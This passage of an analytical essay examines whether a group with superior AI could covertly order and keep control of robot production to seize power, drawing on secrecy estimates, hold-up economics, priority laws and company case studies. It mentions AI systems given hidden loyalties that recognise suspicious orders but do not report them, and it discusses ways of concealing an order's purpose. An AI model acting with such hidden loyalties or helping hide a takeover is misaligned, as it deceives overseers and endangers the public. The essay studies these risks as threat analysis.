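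The number of people who know the purpose matters more than the number who handle the parts. If each of n people has a chance p of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others, the chance that it survives for t years is

S = (1 − p)^(nt)

If p is 1% (another invented figure), ten people have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a year, and 500 people have less than a 1% chance. People's reasons for keeping quiet matter as much as how many people know. If p is only 0.01%, as it might be for workers with security clearances who believe in the project, 500 people have a 95% chance. The formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, which ended all three secrets.

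Agility's plans imply a workforce of about 500 to assemble 10,000 humanoids a year. All 500 workers would know what the robots were for if they were obviously weapons, but if they were ordinary humanoids, perhaps only the ten people in the group would know. Forethought points out that AI could keep the group small by doing research that would otherwise need human staff.

A year of secrecy doesn't look especially long compared with these cases. The supergun orders continued for nearly two years after the first warning, and the U-2's purpose stayed hidden from the American public for much longer. Hiding a purpose from intelligence agencies is harder than hiding it from a machine shop, as Khan discovered. But those agencies were looking for foreigners buying nuclear equipment, and it is less clear that anyone watches a domestic AI company's purchases of gears and motors in the same way.

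### The cases nobody knows about

Historians can study only the secret orders that came out, so if others were never discovered, the known cases make secrecy look harder than it is. Iraq's purchases suggest that there could be many undiscovered orders. The US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. Most of the goods also had civilian uses. By the time the department published the list of licences in March 1991, American planes had bombed much of the equipment in the Gulf War. History Today's *Hidden Assets* counts more than forty Western companies in Iraq's weapons effort, and the two British steel firms are among the best known.

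There is also a bias in the other direction, because a supplier that recognises a bad order and turns it down usually leaves no public trace. The request for aiming equipment is on record only because the gun became a scandal. Perhaps shops regularly refuse such work and the buyers give up, in which case suppliers are better at spotting dangerous orders than the famous failures suggest. Three cases are too few to show how often suppliers catch these orders or miss them.

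### What better AI would change

Nobody seems to have tested how far AI could hide or reveal the purpose of an order, so this paragraph is conjecture. A very capable AI might design a machine entirely from ordinary parts, with no unusual steel or instruments for a supplier to notice. Some machines would still need special parts for physical reasons. The U-2 had to fly higher than any standard altimeter could measure, so it needed one that read to 80,000 feet. A warehouse robot has no such needs, and its designer already has legitimate reasons to choose ordinary parts, which are cheaper and arrive sooner. An innocent group and a dangerous one might therefore order the same parts.

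AI could also help the authorities by comparing orders placed with different suppliers. Software might have linked the tubes at Walter Somers to those at Forgemasters within seconds, though a clerk with a card index could have done so too if anyone had written the warnings down. Most of the failures in 1988 were in keeping records and passing them on. AI might help with this by logging every call and reminding officials to follow it up, but someone would still have to give it access to the intelligence reports.

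Comparing orders works best when each one contains at least a weak clue. An order for an ordinary robot joint has an L of about 1 in the formula for combining clues, so combining a thousand such orders leaves the estimate unchanged. Software could still add up the joints and estimate the size of the robot force, just as the repeated 2,208 was a clue to the number of centrifuges. It would then have to judge whether the customer had a good reason to want so many, and experts can be confidently wrong about that, as they were with the Iraqi tubes.

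The group would, by assumption, have better AI than the officials looking for it, but the officials could have better data. They could in principle see every customer's orders, while the group would see only its own. That advantage might disappear if suppliers and officials checked orders with AI made by the company that placed them. Forethought warns that an AI developer's leaders could give its systems secret loyalties that are very hard to detect. Such a system could recognize what every order was for without reporting any of them.

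## Who controls production after the order is placed?

Even a group that hides its purpose perfectly has to wait months for its robots. During that time the supplier could demand more money, or a government could claim the production line for its own work. The control premise requires the group to keep its supply until the robots are delivered, and to keep getting spare parts after that.

### How a supplier can raise the price

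Economists call it hold-up when one side of a deal waits until the other has committed money it can't recover, then demands better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) traces the danger to investments that are worth much more with the present partner than with anyone else. A steel mould for one robot's thigh is an extreme example because it would be scrap to any other customer.

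Suppose the group agrees to pay a contract manufacturer $5,000 per robot to assemble 10,000 robots, plus $20 million for tooling that fits only that factory's line (all the figures in this example are invented). Before signing, it could have gone to several other firms on similar terms. Once the tooling is in place, leaving would mean buying a second set for $20 million and losing four months. If the group values each month at $10 million, leaving would cost it $60 million, or $6,000 per robot. The manufacturer could therefore raise its price to almost $11,000 before the group would be better off going elsewhere. In general,

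largest price rise per unit = (S + D × T) / n

where S is the cost of new tooling, D is what a month's delay costs the customer, T is the number of months lost and n is the number of units still to come. The two sides would probably settle somewhere below the maximum.

Under the formula, the maximum price rise is larger for a group in a hurry. If the group's lead over rivals made each month worth $100 million, the maximum would be $42,000 per robot. The group could try to hide its urgency, but paying extra for rushed samples would already have revealed it.

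Hold-up can also work against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer had spent $20 million of its own on the line and could recover only $5 million by using it for other work, the group could threaten to leave unless the manufacturer gave up as much as $15 million. Each side therefore wants the other to pay for anything useful only for their deal.

A customer may have many bidders before it signs a contract but only one realistic supplier a few months later. Oliver Williamson called this change in bargaining position the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

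The standard example of hold-up, between General Motors and its car-body supplier Fisher Body, is disputed. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) revisits the case. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus a fixed margin. On the traditional account, demand then soared, Fisher exploited the terms by producing inefficiently, and GM bought the whole company in 1926 to escape the contract. The economist Ronald Coase later studied the records and concluded that no such hold-up took place. GM had also owned 60% of Fisher since 1919. Studies of many other industries do find that firms are more likely to own a stage of production when it is hard to write a contract for it. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that hold-up is the reason.

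### What the contract leaves out

The group's contract could forbid price rises, but the manufacturer could still move its best technicians to another customer's line or charge heavily for every small change. If the programme were open, the group could sue. A court might award damages a year or two later, but those would not give the group the robots it had needed.

No contract covers everything that might happen. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights over an asset, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. They define ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. So if the contract doesn't specify whether the production line runs on Sundays, the factory's owner decides.

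A group with an AI advantage would run into such gaps in its contracts more often than most customers because it would keep redesigning its product. If its AI found a better wrist in week nine, a contract for the old wrist would give it no right to the new one. The group would have to ask the supplier, which could set its own price for the change. AI might draft a contract that set prices in advance for thousands of possible changes, but the supplier would have to understand it before signing, and might not want to sign something that only the customer's AI had fully worked through.

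Owning the factory has a drawback too. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the managers of an acquired firm become less productive because they lose control, so the purchase makes sense only if the buyer gains more than they lose. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* treats control rights like any other good, sometimes best held by one owner and sometimes best split. The managers of a gear plant, for example, may know a lot about grinding but have little reason to keep improving it for a new owner. If AI could do those managers' jobs, the group would lose less by buying the plant, so better AI strengthens the case for owning factories as well as the case for ordering from them.

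### Refusal, reporting and spare parts

A supplier can also stop work altogether. It might do so because a regular customer offers more money, because its bank is nervous, or because someone has worked out what the robots are for. In the last case, it could tell the authorities or ask for money to keep quiet, and a group with a secret programme could not report that demand without exposing the programme.

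The supplier's workers may object even if its managers don't. In 1974, workers at a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to repair jet engines for the Chilean air force, whose planes had bombed the presidential palace in the 1973 coup. The engines sat at the plant for about four years, until someone took them away one night in 1978.

The refusal in East Kilbride came too late to affect the coup. Suppliers that knew nothing about a group's plans would be in a similar position, because they would learn what the robots were for only when the robots did something alarming. By then, the suppliers could refuse only repairs, spare parts and further orders.

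How much that mattered would depend on how long the group needed its robots. Suppose, as before, that a robot's hands last six months, and also that the hands' ages are evenly spread and the group has no spares. If deliveries stopped, half the robots would have worn-out hands after three months. The group might be able to seize a capital in that time, but it would need the robots for longer to hold a country. It could stockpile a year's supply, but it would have to order two extra sets of hands for every robot. That would use up scarce gears and give the hand maker reason to be suspicious.

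### When a government comes first

A government can put other orders ahead of a customer's, as the United States can under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 101 lets the president require firms to give certain orders priority, and the president has delegated this power to several departments. An order with an official priority rating is called a rated order. If a factory can't deliver both a rated order and an ordinary one on time, it has to put the rated one first. It also passes the rating on to its suppliers, so the priority extends to makers of small components. Most industrial goods have two rating levels, DO and DX, and DX orders take precedence over DO orders.

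The newest rules are for energy. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), due to take effect on 4 December, adapts procedures that the Department of Energy already used. It covers both rated orders and allocation orders, with which the government directs how scarce supplies are used. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that firms must accept rated orders, with some exceptions, and that wilful violations are a crime. The relevant system for a robot maker would be a similar one that the Commerce Department runs for most industrial goods.

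A priority rating helped GM's ventilator project, but government orders can also displace a factory's existing customers. The drug company Horizon Therapeutics rented capacity from a contract manufacturer, Catalent, to produce Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020 Horizon announced that Catalent had to cancel production slots it had guaranteed, because the government had ordered Catalent to make COVID-19 vaccines. Horizon couldn't resume supply until the following spring. A displaced customer can't expect compensation from the factory, because the Act protects firms from liability for delays that result from obeying it.

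The Act also has uses that wouldn't displace anyone. President Trump invoked it in June 2026 after a war with Iran had strained American weapon stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). But Roque (2026) explains in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that the Pentagon was interested in voluntary agreements, which let competing firms discuss supply problems without breaking competition law.

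Governments can also stop shipments, as happened with NVIDIA's H20 chip. Huawei lost far more after American export controls in 2020 stopped TSMC from making the phone processors Huawei designed. Huawei's phone sales collapsed the next year. The company still had its designs and engineers, but no other foundry could legally make its most advanced chips.

These powers are strongest at borders. If an American company buys brackets from an American machine shop, there is no export to prohibit, and officials would need another legal reason to intervene. They could place rated orders with the shop, but only for things the government needed. They could also go to court once they had evidence of a crime.

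The Act would help a group inside the government. A head of state who wanted robots could have officials rate the orders, as long as they called the robots necessary for national defence. Suppliers could then refuse only on the grounds the rules allow, which would weaken one of the few checks that renting leaves in place.

### Whether the goods match the design

Customers also have to trust that the factory made what they ordered. They usually worry that it will cheat to save money. NASA announced in 2019 that an aluminium supplier, Sapa Profiles, had falsified test results for nearly two decades. NASA blamed the company's metal for two failed satellite launches, which had cost more than $700 million.

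A customer can catch many faults by testing a sample. If a share q of the parts is bad and the customer tests m of them at random, the chance that it misses the problem is roughly

(1 − q)^m

If 1% of the parts are bad, testing 300 leaves about a 5% chance of missing every bad one. This assumes the test can reveal the fault. A pull test will expose a weak alloy, but a chip with a few extra circuits may pass every test its designer thought of.

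Deliberate tampering is rarer and harder to detect. In September 2024, thousands of pagers bought by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded because Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in them before delivery. Hezbollah had chosen pagers because it thought phones were too easy to track. A group preparing to fight a state with robots it had ordered would have to consider that the state might already have compromised its suppliers.

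Very capable AI could help check parts by comparing X-rays of them with the design, or by noticing that a motor drew slightly too much current. Someone would still have to take a few robots apart to inspect them. Making more parts in-house would reduce the risk from outside suppliers but not remove it, because almost nobody makes their own chips.

### Why rich buyers build

Some of the best-funded hardware projects of 2026 involve new factories. The people behind them had varied reasons for choosing to build, beyond any distrust of suppliers.

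Terafab, the chip plant that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas, is the most ambitious example. Musk said, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips" (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). One type of chip would be mainly for cars and Optimus robots, and another for computing in space. Musk also said that the project would be unnecessary if TSMC could make the "staggeringly" large number of chips his companies wanted, and that his companies would remain TSMC's customers (Mujtaba, *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist*). His complaint is about quantity and doesn't suggest that he fears TSMC will cheat him or cut him off.

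Work on Terafab so far has mostly been on the foundations, which Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, reported in late September had been poured. In October Musk set a target of volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a chip plant takes two to three years to build and one or two more to ramp up. Counting from the announcement in March 2026, Terafab would then reach volume production between early 2029 and early 2031.

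Terafab has informally told equipment makers that it wants to produce a million wafers a month after 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. That is about 70% of TSMC's present capacity by wafer count. A group that needed 50 wafers of robot processors would have no use for a plant that size, and would have to wait years for it if it did.

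Building a factory also creates new dependence on suppliers and partners. Terafab plans to use Intel's manufacturing process and needs machines from the Dutch company ASML and others. Musk says these suppliers will speed up their deliveries (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*), and the procurement team has asked Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months. SpaceX warned investors that neither Intel nor Tesla was obliged to stay in the project. It also admitted that it buys all its AI processors by individual purchase order, with no long-term contracts (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*), so even one of the richest buyers in the world has little contractual control over its chip supply.

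1X, a humanoid maker based in California, comes closer to building for the sake of control. It makes motors, batteries and other critical components for its NEO robot at a 58,000-square-foot plant in Hayward, and says on its *NEO Factory* page that "we don't just order parts from suppliers". The plant turns raw materials into specialised parts, according to The Robot Report. In a press release reposted by ohsem.me, 1X gives its reasons as faster iteration, higher safety standards and efficient scaling, and contrasts itself with competitors that rely on Chinese suppliers. Faster iteration is partly a matter of control, since an engineer can try a different motor winding without renegotiating with a supplier.

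1X's plant had more than 200 workers and an intended capacity of 10,000 robots a year. That is about 0.17 robots per square foot a year, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for a humanoid factory, even though 1X makes many of its own parts there. The capacity figure comes from a press release, so the comparison is weak evidence until 1X reaches that output.

Assembling robots in-house can also be cheap. Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, found that most workers on the motor floor of the Chinese company Unitree were using old-fashioned winding machines. Unitree made almost 32,000 robots in 2025, many of them four-legged, with machinery worth about $1.7 million on its books, or roughly $50 per robot. A small group could easily afford such equipment, but it would have to hire people to run it. Renting is attractive because it avoids that hiring.

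Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, had several reasons to build its own factories. *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that the company finished its first Fury drone at its Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio in July 2026, after receiving a $310 million grant from the state's development corporation, JobsOhio. The plant had more than 300 employees by October (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026). Anduril's next big plant, Arsenal-2, will make submarine parts. *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America’s Submarine Industrial Base* (Seapower Magazine, 2026) puts Anduril's share of the $6.6 billion investment at $3.7 billion. When public money pays for a good part of an expansion, the decision to build is weak evidence that the company wanted control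 over production.

Anduril also tries not to need special factories. It designs weapons around commercial parts and ordinary manufacturing methods, so that it can find more suppliers and train workers quickly. Fury, for example, uses a business-jet engine. When Anduril introduced its Barracuda missiles, it said they needed half as many parts and 95% fewer tools than competing products. Designing weapons this way lowers S and T in the hold-up formula, because a part that any competent shop can make is easy to move to another shop.

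Apptronik, a humanoid maker in Texas, designs its Apollo robot itself and plans to have the contract manufacturer Jabil build it. According to *Apptronik vertical integration of actuators*, a short profile by the market research firm Sacra, Apollo will also work in the Jabil factories that are eventually to make it. Jabil would then be Apptronik's customer as well as its supplier, so both would have something to lose from a dispute. Sacra thinks it is important for a humanoid company to control the design of the critical parts, but not necessary to make every part itself.

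None of these companies has publicly said that it decided to build because of a hold-up by a supplier, although a company that still needed its suppliers would be unlikely to say so. A supply shortage explains Terafab, and subsidies help explain Anduril's decision. 1X is the best evidence that companies build to gain control over production, since it says it wants to be able to change its design quickly. A group with an AI advantage would want this even more.

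### When the customer has the upper hand

Large customers often dictate terms to their suppliers, despite the risk of hold-up. They can prepay, which gives the supplier money to expand and a legal duty to deliver. NVIDIA's inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments came to $145 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers can own the tooling, as Apple does, and threaten to move it. They can also qualify a second supplier. IBM insisted on this for the processor in its first personal computer, so Intel had to license its design to AMD.

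In the earlier example, if a second factory already had the tooling and could take over within a month, S would be zero and T would be one. The largest price rise would fall from $6,000 to $1,000 per robot. The second set of tools would cost $20 million but reduce the group's exposure by $50 million. In a shortage, though, the second factory may be full and would then offer hardly any protection.

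Prepayment has a similar weakness, because a customer that has already paid can no longer threaten to withhold the money. It also doesn't ensure that the supplier can make the product. In 2013 Apple agreed to advance GT Advanced Technologies $578 million to make sapphire for Apple's devices. GT accepted terms that strongly favoured Apple, but it couldn't produce enough good sapphire and filed for bankruptcy within a year.

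The group's power over a supplier would depend mostly on how large its order is relative to the supplier's business. At an average electronics contract manufacturer, a $300 million order would make the group by far the most important customer. The owner would be reluctant to upset the group, especially if a million-robot order might follow. TSMC wouldn't notice the loss of a 50-wafer order. The group would therefore have the most power over makers of castings, brackets and simple boards, which it could replace anyway, and the least over the chip foundries and gear makers it couldn't do without.

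An AI developer might have leverage that Apple lacks. If a gear maker relied on the group's AI to program its machines and prepare its quotations, the group could threaten to cut off access. Each side would then depend on the other, which tends to discourage both from cheating. But the gear maker would have to accept that dependence first, and a cautious one would keep a second AI supplier for the same reason the group wanted a second source of gears.
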